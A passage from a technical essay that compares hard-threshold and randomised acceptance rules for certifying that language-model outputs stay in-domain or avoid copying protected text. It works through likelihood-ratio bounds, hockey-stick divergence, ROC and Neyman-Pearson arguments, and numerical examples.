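| A (in) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | always | 0.40 |
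| B (in) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 times in 3 | 0.20 |
| C (out) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 time in 10 | 0.02 |
| D (in) | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.10 | always | 0.10 |
| Abstain | | | | | 0.50 | | 0.28 |

L proposes in-domain answers with a total probability of 0.80. The hard rule rejects all of B, which has probability 0.30, so its false rejection rate is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5 per cent. The randomised rule rejects only a third of B, with probability 0.10, so its false rejection rate is 12.5 per cent. But its true rejection rate is 90 per cent, down from 100 under the hard rule, because it accepts C one time in ten.

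The randomised rule returns C with probability 0.02, which equals its certificate. The hard rule has the same certificate for C but never returns it for this prompt. But if another prompt made L propose C with probability 0.02, the ratio would be exactly 2, and the hard rule would accept C every time. The certificate must hold for that prompt too, so it can't be smaller for the hard rule.

With two attempts, C's certificate doubles to 0.04. The randomised rule returns C with probability 0.0256, and the hard rule still never returns it. The hard rule now returns A more often than the randomised rule does, with probability 0.60 compared with 0.51. This is because the hard rule's first attempt fails more often, so it more often makes a second attempt that can return A.

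The example favours the randomised rule because B is only 0.58 bits over the limit, well within the average bonus. A real answer of a hundred tokens with an excess of 0.1 bits per token would be 10 bits over, and the randomised rule would reject it almost as reliably as the hard rule does.

### Steeper and gentler rules

The proof uses only the fact that the randomised rule's acceptance probability never exceeds c/r, so any filter that stays within this limit has the same certificate. For instance, a deployer could use a second classifier to lower the acceptance probability of suspicious answers without redoing the proof.

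One convenient family of rules accepts an answer with probability

min(1, (c/r)^β),

where the exponent β sets how steeply acceptance falls above the cap. The randomised rule has β = 1. If r is above the cap, c/r is less than 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. Every β of 1 or more therefore respects the limit and keeps the bound. As β grows, the acceptance probability of any answer above the cap approaches 0, while answers at or below the cap always pass. The hard-threshold rule is the limit of this process. In terms of the random bonus, the average falls from 1.44 bits to 1.44/β bits and eventually vanishes.

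For the four answers above, again with one attempt, the family gives:

| β | Returns B (certificate 0.20) | Returns C (certificate 0.02) | False rejection rate | True rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.063 | 6.9% | 68.4% |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 12.5% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.002 | 20.8% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.000002 | 32.6% | 99.999% |
| Hard rule | 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 100% |

A deployer can therefore choose any trade-off in the table from the β = 1 row down without changing the certificate. Among the exponents that keep the bound, β = 1 gives the rule that accepts the most inputs.

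The row for β = 0.5 breaks the certificates for both B and C. When β is below 1, an answer above the cap comes out of a single attempt with probability

L(y|x) × (c × G(y)/L(y|x))^β = (c × G(y))^β × L(y|x)^(1−β).

L(y|x) no longer cancels, so a prompt that makes the answer y more likely under L also makes the system more likely to return it. Since L(y|x) is at most 1, a weaker bound of (c × G(y))^β still holds for each attempt, and a prompt that made L produce y with probability 1 would reach that bound.

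The loss is severe when certificates are small. With β = 0.5, a certificate of 10⁻¹⁴ becomes 10⁻⁷. A deployer who wanted to keep ε at 10⁻⁹ would have to choose the cap so that c × G(y) was at most 10⁻¹⁸. For the invented 12-token answer, where the guide assigns each token a probability of 0.03, the largest permitted k would fall from 2.57 to about 0.08. The filter would then reject nearly every answer to which L assigns a noticeably higher probability than the guide does.

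With β = 0.5 and a cap of 1, an answer above the cap comes out with probability √(L × G), the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. Vyas and colleagues also use a geometric mean, in an algorithm that combines two safe models. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it limits the average log ratio over the system's outputs, not the log ratio of each one. To bound the probability of a particular event, they have to assume that the log ratio is seldom far from its mean, and they add the probability that it is far from the mean to the bound. Even if that added probability were one in a million, it would be far larger than a certificate of 10⁻¹⁴.

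A deployer could end up with a β below 1 by accident. VALID compares the likelihood ratio per token with 2^k, so it may seem natural to base the acceptance probability on the ratio per token as well:

min(1, 2^k/r^(1/N)) = min(1, (c/r)^(1/N)).

This is the family's rule with β = 1/N. Averaging over tokens doesn't change the decisions of a hard threshold, because taking the Nth root of both r and c doesn't change which is larger. But it does change their quotient, which sets the randomised rule's acceptance probability.

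For the ten-token off-topic answer, the ratio per token is 10 and 2^k is 4, so this rule would accept the answer 40 per cent of the time instead of once in 9,500. The system would return it with probability 4 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly 4,000 times its supposed certificate of about 10⁻¹⁴. For a single attempt, the bound that still holds is 2^k times the geometric mean of the guide's token probabilities, which is 0.04 here and doesn't tighten as the answer gets longer. The cap should include the length adjustment, c = 2^(kN), and the filter must compare that cap with the ratio for the whole answer.

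## How often each rule accepts under the same bound

Among the exponents that keep VALID's certificate, β = 1 accepts the most answers. In fact, no acceptance rule of any form can accept more. Suppose a filter accepts a proposed answer y with probability a(y), which may also depend on the prompt. A single attempt then returns y with probability L(y|x) × a(y), and the certificate requires this product to be at most c × G(y). Dividing both sides by L(y|x) gives a(y) ≤ c/r, and no probability exceeds 1, so

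a(y) ≤ min(1, c/r).

The right-hand side is the randomised rule. For every prompt, this rule accepts each answer at least as often as any other filter with the same single-attempt bound.

For a deterministic filter, a(y) is either 0 or 1, so it must be 0 for every answer above the cap. The hard-threshold rule accepts all the others, so no deterministic filter with the same bound can accept more. The gap between the two rules is therefore due entirely to randomness.

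The argument covers one attempt at a time. The certificate for T attempts is T × c × G(y), and a system that nearly always accepts the first proposal for a prompt uses little of that allowance. In principle, a filter could use a higher cap for such a prompt, but setting that cap would require knowing the filter's acceptance rate for certain, and nobody can compute that rate exactly.

### The acceptance rate and the hockey-stick divergence

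Adding up the single-attempt output probabilities gives the randomised rule's acceptance rate,

ν = Σ min(L(y|x), c × G(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The rejection rate is the part of L that lies above the cap:

1 − ν = Σ max(0, L(y|x) − c × G(y)).

When c is a constant, this second sum is the hockey-stick divergence of L from G at level c, named after the graph of max(0, r − c), which is flat up to c and then rises in a straight line. At c = 1 it equals the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of answers. Block and Polyanskiy's *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) traces the divergence to Polyanskiy's 2010 work on coding for noisy channels and mentions its later use in differential privacy. Vyas and colleagues derive the same expression for the rejection rate of smooth-CP-k,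 without using the name. Under VALID's per-token limit, the cap depends on the answer's length. Both formulas still hold when each answer has its own cap, but the second sum is then not strictly a hockey-stick divergence.

Under the randomised rule, each answer above the cap adds c × G(y) to the acceptance rate, while under the hard rule it adds nothing. The difference is therefore

ν(randomised) − ν(hard) = c × G(r > c),

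where G(r > c) is the probability that the guide, writing by itself, produces an answer whose ratio exceeds the cap. In the four-answer example this is 2 × 0.11 = 0.22, which is the gap between acceptance rates of 0.72 and 0.50.

The gap in acceptance rate depends on how far the rejected proposals lie above the limit, because the randomised rule accepts a fraction 2^(−s) of proposals that are s bits over. Suppose the hard rule rejects 10 per cent of proposals. If all of these are one bit over, the randomised rule accepts half of them, which raises the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points. If all are ten bits over, the increase is about 0.01 points. If they are spread evenly across the ten bits above the limit, it is about 1.4 points.

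The hockey-stick divergence also limits how closely any certified system can follow L, even one that rewrites answers instead of filtering them. If a system gives every answer a probability of at most c × G(y), it falls short of L by at least L(y|x) − c × G(y) on each answer above the cap. These shortfalls add up to the divergence, so the system's total variation distance from L is at least that large. With one attempt, and with abstention counted as an output, the randomised rule has exactly this distance. No system with the same certificate can stay closer to L. (Consensus sampling, which compares several reference models, has a related optimality property.)

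Similar limits exist for a related problem, in which a reference model writes N texts and a procedure picks one of them to try to imitate a different target model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that no selection procedure can closely imitate the target if N is too small relative to the hockey-stick divergence between the two models. Block and Polyanskiy show that rejection sampling is essentially optimal for this problem.

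VALID could in theory also have the guide write the answers and the filter accept each with probability min(1, r/c). One attempt would return y with probability min(L(y|x), c × G(y))/c, so the accepted answers would have the same distribution as under the randomised rule, but each attempt would be c times less likely to succeed. With a cap of 2²⁰, the system would need about a million times as many attempts, which is a good reason to sample answers from L instead.

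### The price of repeated attempts

Unlimited attempts loosen the copyright filters' bound by a factor of 1/ν. Theorem 3.5 of Vyas and colleagues states the resulting guarantee in bits, for both CP-k and smooth-CP-k. The final output is within

k + log₂(1/ν) bits

of the safe model. At an acceptance rate of one in eight, repetition adds 3 bits. The number of attempts is of the order of 1/ν.

The theorem also says that the output distribution moves from the original model's by at most 1 − ν in total variation. For the hard rule the distance is exactly 1 − ν, because the filter removes that much probability and shares it out among the accepted texts. The randomised rule can do better than the limit, since some of the probability goes back to texts that the filter had only partly suppressed. (In the four-answer example the distance is 0.19 and the limit is 0.28.)

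A higher k raises ν but weakens the first term of the guarantee. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k to the median log ratio, so that half of the proposals pass and repetition adds only one bit to the bound. They warn that the outputs could then differ substantially from those of the original model.

VALID's factor of T and the 1/ν in Theorem 3.5 are both upper limits on the exact multiplier for T attempts, which in terms of ν is

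(1 − (1 − ν)^T)/ν.

This is the expected number of attempts, so it is at most T. It is also at most 1/ν, because its numerator is at most 1. The table gives its base-2 logarithm, which is the number of bits that repetition adds for a single prompt.

| Acceptance rate ν | 5 attempts | 64 attempts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.03 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
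| 0.001 | 2.32 | 5.95 | 9.97 |
| 0.000001 | 2.32 | 6.00 | 19.93 |

The bottom rows matter most for a topic filter, which should reject nearly everything on off-topic prompts. Nobody can prove a useful lower bound on ν that holds for all prompts, so a certificate covering every prompt can use only the factor of T.

The multiplier falls as ν rises, so if the deployer knows both acceptance rates, the randomised rule's bound on any prompt is at least as tight as the hard rule's. The published certificate doesn't reflect this advantage because it uses T for both rules.

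A higher ν also means fewer abstentions. All T attempts fail with probability (1 − ν)^T, which is at most e^(−νT), so about 4.6/ν attempts are enough to keep this probability below 1 per cent. If the randomised rule raised ν from 0.10 to 0.12 on some prompt, the number of attempts needed would fall from 47 to 39.

### A guarantee from the distance between the models

Theorem 3.6 of Vyas and colleagues gives a minimum for ν when the proposal model is not too far from the safe models. Their distance d is the sum, over all texts, of the amount by which the proposal model's probability exceeds the smallest probability that any safe model gives. With a single reference model, d is the total variation distance between L and G. The theorem requires d to be less than 1, and it says:

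- for smooth-CP-k, at any k ≥ 0, ν ≥ 1 − d;
- for CP-k, once k ≥ log₂(2/(1 − d)), ν ≥ (1 − d)/(1 + d).

The result for the smooth rule follows from the hockey-stick formula. At k = 0 the cap is 1 and the rejection rate is exactly d, and raising the cap can only lower that rate.

The hard rule needs the extra condition because it can reject every text when the cap is low. Suppose the guide assigns 1 per cent of its probability to texts L never produces and distributes the rest in the same proportions as L. Every text L can propose then has a ratio of 1/0.99, about 1.01. With a cap of 1, the hard rule rejects all of them, although d is only 0.01. The randomised rule accepts 99 per cent of proposals.

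To see what a higher cap achieves, let R be the share of L's proposals that the hard rule rejects. Each rejected text is more than c times as probable under L as under G, so G gives all of them together less than R/c. The difference between the two, which is at least R − R/c, cannot exceed d. This gives R ≤ d × c/(c − 1), and setting c = 2/(1 − d) gives the theorem's figure. (One inequality in the printed proof points the wrong way, but the result stands.)

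With d = 0.5, the smooth rule at k = 0 accepts at least half of all proposals, so its guarantee is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. The hard rule needs k = 2 and accepts at least a third, so its guarantee is 2 + 1.58 = 3.58 bits. The higher cap accounts for 2 of the 2.58 bits of difference.

| Distance d | Smooth rule at k = 0, bits | Hard rule at its lowest permitted k, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
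| 0.9 | 3.32 | 8.57 |
| 0.99 | 6.64 | 15.28 |

The table gives worst-case bounds, and the actual gap is usually much smaller. For the hard rule to reach its worst case at d = 0.5, L must put two-thirds of its probability on texts whose ratio is just above 4, and the rest on texts to which the guide assigns at least as much probability as L does. The hard rule then rejects two-thirds of the proposals at c = 4. If the deployer raises the cap very slightly, the rule accepts everything, and the certified bound falls from 3.58 bits to about 2.

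Domain certification is even further from the worst case. L answers a particular question that the guide isn't given, so the two models spread their probability very differently and d is close to 1 on almost any prompt. If every answer to a medical question has ten tokens and a ratio of 1,024, like the in-domain answer in the artificial example, then d is 0.999 and Theorem 3.6 guarantees 10 bits for the smooth rule and 22 for the hard rule. But at a limit of 10 bits, both rules accept all these answers, with a bound of exactly 10 bits. The theorem is useful for comparing two similar models, as in the copyright setting, but almost uninformative here. The formula for c × G(r > c) is more useful for VALID because it uses the actual cap.

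Corollary 3.7 applies the theorem to two safe models, q₁ and q₂, trained on separate halves of the data. If q₁ is also the proposal model, d is the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂. At k = 0, smooth-CP-k accepts a text with probability min(1, q₂/q₁), so it returns each text in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. Its guarantee is log₂(1/(1 − d)) bits.

The bounds that Vyas and colleagues give for the two rules differ by log₂(2(1 + d)/(1 − d)), which is 2.6 bits at d = 0.5 and 8.6 at d = 0.99. They say the hard rule loses only a constant number of bits, which is fair only if the two models are reasonably close.

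The guarantee for this minimum distribution was measured one token at a time, using two language models trained on separate parts of a web corpus. It averaged 0.51 bits per token for models with 125 million parameters and 0.23 for models with 350 million. The second figure is about 7 per cent of the entropy of the next token, so a safe model's probability for a long text would normally shrink much faster than the allowance grows. Combining the models didn't harm prediction, and the larger pair's loss fell slightly, from 3.2 to 3.16.

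### What the copyright experiments found

Vyas and colleagues first tested whole-output rejection on images, using the hard rule. They added many copies of two images, which stood in for copyrighted works, to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The copies made up about 2 per cent of the training set. They trained one diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, on the full set. They trained two others on half of the data each, and each half contained only one of the two works. The model trained on the full set reproduced both works.

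The log ratios of the model's outputs fell into two separate clusters, and the higher cluster consisted exactly of the copied images. A threshold of k = 500 lay between them. The filter removed 3.5 per cent of the images, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model was a copy, compared with about 70 expected without the filter. The final guarantee was just over 500 bits, which is small compared with the roughly 7,680 bits needed to specify a typical CIFAR-10 image. If the safe model's probabilities are realistic, the bound on the probability of an exact copy is therefore below 2^(−7,000). The bound doesn't cover near copies, which could be far more likely.

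Nobody ran the randomised rule on these images. It would probably have made nearly the same decisions as the deterministic rule, because the ratios separate cleanly and an image even 20 bits over the limit has only a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

*Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* later reported less encouraging bounds for CP-k on next-word prediction. Across thresholds of 7, 5, 3 and 1, a lower threshold didn't necessarily give a tighter guarantee. At a threshold of 1, the final bound was still above 1 for most prompts. This can happen under Theorem 3.5 because lowering k also lowers ν. With the hard rule, a small cut in k can remove most of the accepted texts and raise the overall bound.

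The randomised rule doesn't have this problem. Halving the cap reduces each term of Σ min(L, c × G) by at most half, so ν also falls by at most half, and k + log₂(1/ν) cannot rise. But with two safe models, neither rule can get k below log₂(1/(1 − d)), where d is the distance between the models. This is because a generator within k bits of both models can give each text at most 2^k times the smaller of their two probabilities, and its own probabilities must add up to 1. VALID has only one guide, so it has no such limit, though a system that matched the guide exactly would also ignore the question.

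The same paper considered adding randomness to the models. Differentially private training, which adds noise while the model learns, gave a guarantee but significantly reduced performance. Raising the temperature tightened the estimated bound, as expected, because it spreads the model's probability more widely. Neither result counts against the randomised acceptance rule, which adds randomness only to the final decision.

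Vijayavallabh compares CP-k with a method that has no acceptance rate, in which a safe model writes n texts and any procedure picks one. Each text is then at most n times as likely as under the safe model, so 64 drafts give a bound of log₂ 64 = 6 bits, however long the text is. At equal guarantees for the whole output, CP-k did worse than this method in every comparison. This is probably because the capable model's ordinary responses, of up to 200 tokens, had an average log ratio of about 247 bits, and a cap of a few bits rejects nearly all such text. Randomised acceptance wouldn't help, since a response 241 bits over the limit passes with probability 2^(−241).

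Picking among drafts is not a practical replacement for VALID, because the guide would have to write the drafts without seeing the prompt. *Is Best-of-N* and similar analyses assume a reference model that reads the prompt.

*Anchored Decoding* avoids rejection by blending the safe and risky models at every token, within a running budget. It takes about 1.1 times as long as the risky model alone. Whole-answer rejection would take about as long at an acceptance rate of 0.9, ignoring scoring time, and much longer at lower rates. One of the paper's experiments is loosely related to the choice between a hard and a gradual rule. A version that used the risky model whenever the budget allowed, and otherwise the safe one, had a worse trade-off between copying and quality than the gradual blend. This is only weak evidence for gradual rules when accepting or rejecting whole answers, because the experiment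 concerned single tokens and a limit on the average log ratio.

The system takes little compute to run, but its guarantee is loose. At the setting its developers used, the budget for a 200-token response is about 866 bits. The median protected passage in Vijayavallabh's tests had a probability of about 2^(−295) under the safe model, so reproducing it with certainty would use about 295 bits. All 758 passages needed fewer bits than the budget, so the certificate would have allowed the system to reproduce any of them with certainty.

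## Which rule separates in-domain from out-of-domain text better

For the same bound, the randomised rule accepts more of what the proposal model writes, and some of the extra text is off-topic. In the four-answer example with a cap of 2, Youden's J is 0.775 for the randomised rule and 0.625 for the hard rule. But if the deployer raises the cap to 3, the hard rule also accepts B and separates the answers perfectly. The randomised rule can't do this at any cap. Its highest J is 0.85, at a cap of 3, where it still accepts C with probability 0.15. Which rule separates the answers better therefore depends on whether the deployer can change the cap.

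### A random threshold is an average of fixed ones

The randomised rule is the hard-threshold rule with a random bonus of B bits added to its limit. B exceeds b bits with probability 2^(−b), and integrating this probability over all positive b gives an average bonus of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

*An Efficient Minibatch Acceptance Test for Metropolis-Hastings* (2016) also turns a random decision into a random threshold, in a sampling algorithm that accepts each proposed step with a probability that rises with a score. That threshold is equally likely to fall above or below its central value, whereas the randomised rule's bonus can only raise the limit, because the rule accepts everything at or below the cap. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) defines a randomised threshold classifier as a probability distribution over thresholds, so a deterministic classifier is the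 special case with all the probability on one value.

This view makes the two rules easy to compare. Take answers of a single length, so that they all have the same limit, t = log₂ c. J is the share of in-domain answers accepted minus the share of out-of-domain answers accepted. For each value of the bonus, the randomised rule is simply a hard rule with its threshold at t + B, so

J_random(t) = the average of J_hard(t + B) over the random bonus B.

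If both rules may use any threshold, the best J of the randomised rule is no higher than the best J of the hard rule. The randomised rule's J is an average of the hard rule's J over different thresholds, and an average can't exceed its largest value. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) makes the same point about decision rules in general. The expected loss of a random rule is an average over deterministic rules, so at least one of those rules must do as well or better.

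The ROC curve shows the same thing at every false rejection rate. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that choosing between two classifiers by coin flip gives a point on the straight line between their points on the plot. The randomised rule mixes infinitely many hard rules, so its point lies on or below the concave envelope of their curve, the shape of a string stretched over the top. If the curve is already concave, it is its own envelope, and the hard rule can match any false rejection rate of the randomised rule and have a true rejection rate at least as high.

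Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that the ROC curve is concave exactly when a higher score is never weaker evidence than a lower one. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions, this requires equal standard deviations. Suppose that in-domain log ratios average 5 bits with a standard deviation of 6, and out-of-domain ones average 17 with a standard deviation of 3. Above 21 bits, a higher ratio is then weaker evidence that the text is out-of-domain, because the in-domain distribution has the longer tail. The ROC curve is not concave there, so a suitable randomised rule could do better than a hard threshold. But a hard threshold of 21 bits already accepts 91 per cent of out-of-domain answers, so nobody would want to use one that high.

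Curves from real test sets usually have small dents because the samples are finite. Gneiting and Vogel describe a standard procedure that pools neighbouring scores to turn such a curve into its envelope. That procedure fits the randomisation to the data, whereas the bonus in the randomised rule has the same distribution whatever the data, so it would fill a dent only by chance.

### What the Neyman-Pearson lemma permits

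Emde and colleagues justify the likelihood ratio as a score by citing the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. Let p_in(y) and p_out(y) be the probabilities of an answer y among in-domain and out-of-domain answers. The lemma concerns rules that reject y if p_out(y)/p_in(y) is above a threshold λ and accept it if the ratio is below λ. Heng and Soh (2025) state in *Know When to Abstain*, for systems that may decline to answer, that no rule with the same false rejection rate as such a rule accepts fewer of the items it should reject.

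The proof in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* puts a price on errors. Suppose a false rejection costs λ and a true rejection earns 1. The aim is then to maximise

true rejection rate − λ × false rejection rate.

Rejecting the answer y adds p_out(y) − λ × p_in(y) to this total, which is positive exactly when the ratio p_out(y) / p_in(y) exceeds λ. Rejecting only those answers therefore gives the highest possible total. A competing rule with an equal or lower false rejection rate can't have a higher true rejection rate, because its total would then exceed this maximum. Randomness doesn't help the competing rule, since rejecting an answer half the time adds only half of that answer's gain or loss.

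The exception is when several answers have the same ratio. Suppose that 100 in-domain answers have only three different ratios, with 90 answers at the lowest, 8 in the middle and 2 at the highest, and that the deployer allows a false rejection rate of 5 per cent. A fixed threshold rejects either 2 or 10 answers. Always rejecting the highest group and rejecting the middle group with probability 3/8 gives an average of 5. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) notes that without such randomisation the ROC curve would be only a finite set of points.

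In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) let the filter accept each input with any probability from 0 to 1, and look for the best filter under limits on both error rates. Their optimal filter randomises only at ties, when the score equals the threshold, and if the set of inputs is finite, a linear program finds the right probabilities. If errors have fixed costs instead of limits, the filter can treat ties in any way. In *SCOD* (2024), the same researchers conclude that a deterministic filter is enough in most practical settings, because ties almost never happen with continuous inputs. Text is discrete, but two long answers will seldom have exactly the same ratio, so ties hardly matter for VALID either.

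The randomised rule decides at random for every answer above the cap, however far above. The lemma does not support this, but it considers only a limit on an average, the false rejection rate. A certificate instead requires the acceptance probability a(y) to be at most c/r for each answer y. Under this kind of constraint, a randomised rule can do better than every deterministic one.

*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a simple example of the same effect under demographic parity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of every group. Only two deterministic classifiers in the example satisfy this constraint. One accepts everybody, the other accepts nobody, and each has an error rate of 1/2. A randomised classifier that also satisfies the constraint has an error rate of 3/8.

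For a certified filter, the best rule for a single attempt is easy to find. J is the sum over all answers of a(y) × (p_in(y) − p_out(y)), so the filter can treat each answer on its own. It should accept as often as the certificate permits if the answer is more probable in the domain than outside it, and otherwise never:

a(y) = min(1, c/r) if p_in(y) > p_out(y), and 0 if not.

The filter with the highest J for a given certificate combines the two rules. It accepts or rejects at random answers that are over the cap but still look in-domain, and it always rejects anything that looks off-topic. The hard-threshold rule alone rejects too much of the first group, while the randomised rule alone accepts some of the second.

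### The ratio is a proxy

*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derives the ideal filter for out-of-distribution detection. As the lemma implies, this filter rejects an input when p_out/p_in is too high. The rule would be straightforward to apply if p_out were known, but a deployer usually has plenty of in-domain text and can only guess what other text will arrive.

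*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a general pretrained language model in place of p_out and a version fine-tuned on in-domain text in place of p_in. It measures success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random out-of-domain text gets a higher score than a random in-domain one. With newsgroup posts as the domain and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the two-model score had an area of 1.000 for both short film-review sentences and full film reviews. The likelihood alone gave 0.008 for the sentences and 0.755 for the full reviews. Reversing the likelihood score would raise the first area to 0.992 but lower the second to 0.245, so the likelihood alone is not a usable score here.

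VALID's ratio differs from theirs because L is conditioned on the prompt. When a patient asks about a rare drug, L(y|x) describes the probable answers to that question, which are all in-domain. The ratio then measures how much more closely the answer fits the question than it fits medical writing in general, so a precise and correct answer can get a high ratio. The ratio may still rank answers well, as it did in the medical experiment, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that it will be the best score.

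The randomised rule depends more on the proxy than the hard rule does. Heng and Soh point out that any increasing function of the ideal ratio works equally well as a score, since a threshold uses only the order of the answers. If L/G puts the answers in the right order, the hard rule can be optimal even when the values of L/G mean nothing. The randomised rule also uses the distance from the cap. It accepts an answer ten bits over the cap about one time in a thousand, whether ten bits is strong or weak evidence of off-topic text. That rate comes from the certificate, which is derived without regard to how often such answers are off-topic.

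### A worked example with three ways of matching

Suppose all answers have the same length, and their log ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 5 bits for in-domain answers and 17 bits for out-of-domain ones. The standard deviation is 3 bits for both groups, so the hard rule's ROC curve is concave. The certificate permits a limit of 8 bits.

The hard rule's threshold of 8 bits is one standard deviation above the in-domain mean and three below the out-of-domain mean. The rule therefore accepts 84.1 per cent of in-domain answers and 0.13 per cent of out-of-domain answers, which gives a J of 0.840.

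The randomised rule accepts all of these too, plus a fraction 2^(−s) of the answers that are s bits over the limit. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the extra share is

exp(a(t − μ) + a²σ²/2) × Φ((μ − aσ² − t)/σ), with a = ln 2,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the domain this gives 69.5 × 0.00104, or 7.2 percentage points. Outside it, the result is 0.0170 × 0.821, or 1.4 points. The randomised rule therefore accepts 91.3 per cent of in-domain answers and 1.5 per cent of out-of-domain ones, and its J is 0.898.

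The table repeats the calculation for other limits. Each row compares the rules under the same certificate.

| Limit (bits) | Hard rule accepts, in / out | J, hard | Randomised rule accepts, in / out | J, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% / 0.003% | 0.500 | 66.3% / 0.21% | 0.661 |
| 8 | 84.1% / 0.13% | 0.840 | 91.3% / 1.5% | 0.898 |
| 9.5 | 93.3% / 0.62% | 0.927 | 96.7% / 3.8% | 0.929 |
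| 11 | 97.7% / 2.3% | 0.954 | 99.0% / 8.6% | 0.903 |

For a fixed certificate, the randomised rule does better than the hard rule at low limits and worse at high ones, because its J is an average of the hard rule's J at higher thresholds. When the limit is well below the best threshold, most of those higher thresholds give a better J. The hard rule performs best at a limit of 11 bits, where every bonus makes the classification worse.

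The crossover point has a neat description. Differentiating the average with respect to t gives

slope of J_random = ln 2 × (J_random − J_hard).

The randomised rule's J rises with the limit while it is higher than the hard rule's J, and peaks where the two are equal. In the example, this happens at about 9.55 bits, where both rules have a J of 0.929. The randomised rule therefore has a higher J than the hard rule only at limits below its own best limit. Near the top of a smooth, symmetrical peak, the randomised rule's best limit is one average bonus, 1.44 bits, below the hard rule's best threshold, and the figures here are very close to that.

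If the deployer can choose any limit, the hard rule separates in-domain from out-of-domain text better. Its best J is 0.954, at 11 bits, while the randomised rule can't get above 0.929.

The hard rule is also better when both rules have the same false rejection rate. To accept 91.3 per cent of in-domain answers, as the randomised rule does with its 8-bit limit, the hard rule needs a limit of 9.09 bits. It then accepts 0.42 per cent of out-of-domain answers, while the randomised rule accepts 1.5 per cent. However, the higher limit makes the hard rule's bound looser by a factor of 2^1.09, or about 2.1.

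In general, a hard rule needs at most 1.44 bits added to its limit to accept at least as much in-domain text as the randomised rule, provided that in-domain answers become steadily rarer above the limit, as they do once the limit is past the peak of their distribution. Each further bit then admits fewer in-domain answers than the last, so a fixed increase of 1.44 bits admits at least as many as a random increase with the same average. This loosens the bound by a factor of about 2.72 (exactly e if the average isn't rounded). In the example, the hard rule with a limit of 9.44 bits accepts 93.1 per cent of in-domain answers and 0.59 per cent of the others, which is better than the randomised rule on both counts.

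I think this is the most useful way to judge how much randomisation helps. The certified bound for a whole answer often has ten or more zeros after the decimal point, and the uncertainty about which forbidden answers are missing from the test set is surely larger than a factor of three. A deployer with a legal or contractual limit on ε may be unable to loosen it by even that factor, but others probably can.

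J also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which favours the randomised rule. At 8 bits, randomising raises in-domain acceptance by 7.2 points and out-of-domain acceptance by 1.4 points, a ratio of about 5.2. If the system receives equal numbers of both kinds of answer, randomising is worthwhile only if accepting an out-of-domain answer does less harm than about five false rejections. If only 1 per cent of the answers are out-of-domain, the break-even figure rises to about 500. An embarrassing recipe on a bank's website may well do less harm than 500 false rejections, while regulated advice from an unlicensed service could easily do more.

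### Better rules with the same certificate

A deployer who must keep the 8-bit limit can also use a steeper rule, with exponent β above 1, or a combined rule that accepts or rejects at random up to a cut-off in the log ratio and rejects everything beyond it. Both keep the certificate. In the example, the cut-off should be 11 bits, because an answer with a lower log ratio is more probable in the domain than outside it.

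| Rule, all with a limit of 8 bits | In-domain accepted | Out-of-domain accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | 84.1% | 0.13% | 0.840 |
| Steeper coin, β = 2 | 88.7% | 0.40% | 0.883 |
| Randomised rule, β = 1 | 91.3% | 1.5% | 0.898 |
| Randomised rule with a cut-off at 11 bits | 91.2% | 0.73% | 0.905 |

The cut-off halves out-of-domain acceptances and barely reduces in-domain ones. The plain randomised rule wastes its allowance on answers far over the limit, nearly all of which are out-of-domain. With these distributions, each extra bit multiplies the odds that an answer is out-of-domain by 3.8 but only halves the probability of acceptance.

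A deployer can estimate a sensible cut-off from a labelled test set, as with any other classification threshold. A poor estimate would worsen the classification but not break the certificate, because rejecting more answers never breaks the limit for a single attempt. If off-topic answers do more harm than false rejections, the cut-off should be lower than 11 bits. As it approaches 8 bits, the rule reverts to the hard threshold.

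### The effect of length

The random bonus doesn't grow with the length of the answer, but the distance from the limit usually does. VALID's limit is k = 2 bits per token, and the artificial off-topic text has a log ratio of 3.32 bits per token. Each token therefore puts the answer another 1.32 bits over the limit, so the randomised rule accepts an answer of N tokens with probability 0.4^N. The table also shows two kinds of in-domain text slightly over the limit.

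| Tokens | Off-topic, 3.32 bits per token | In-domain, 2.5 bits per token | In-domain, 2.1 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 |
| 128 | 2⁻¹⁶⁹ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 0.0001 |

The hard rule rejects everything in the table. At one token, the randomised rule lets through a large share of the off-topic text. At 128 tokens, the two rules make practically the same decisions, even for in-domain text that is only 5 per cent over the limit.

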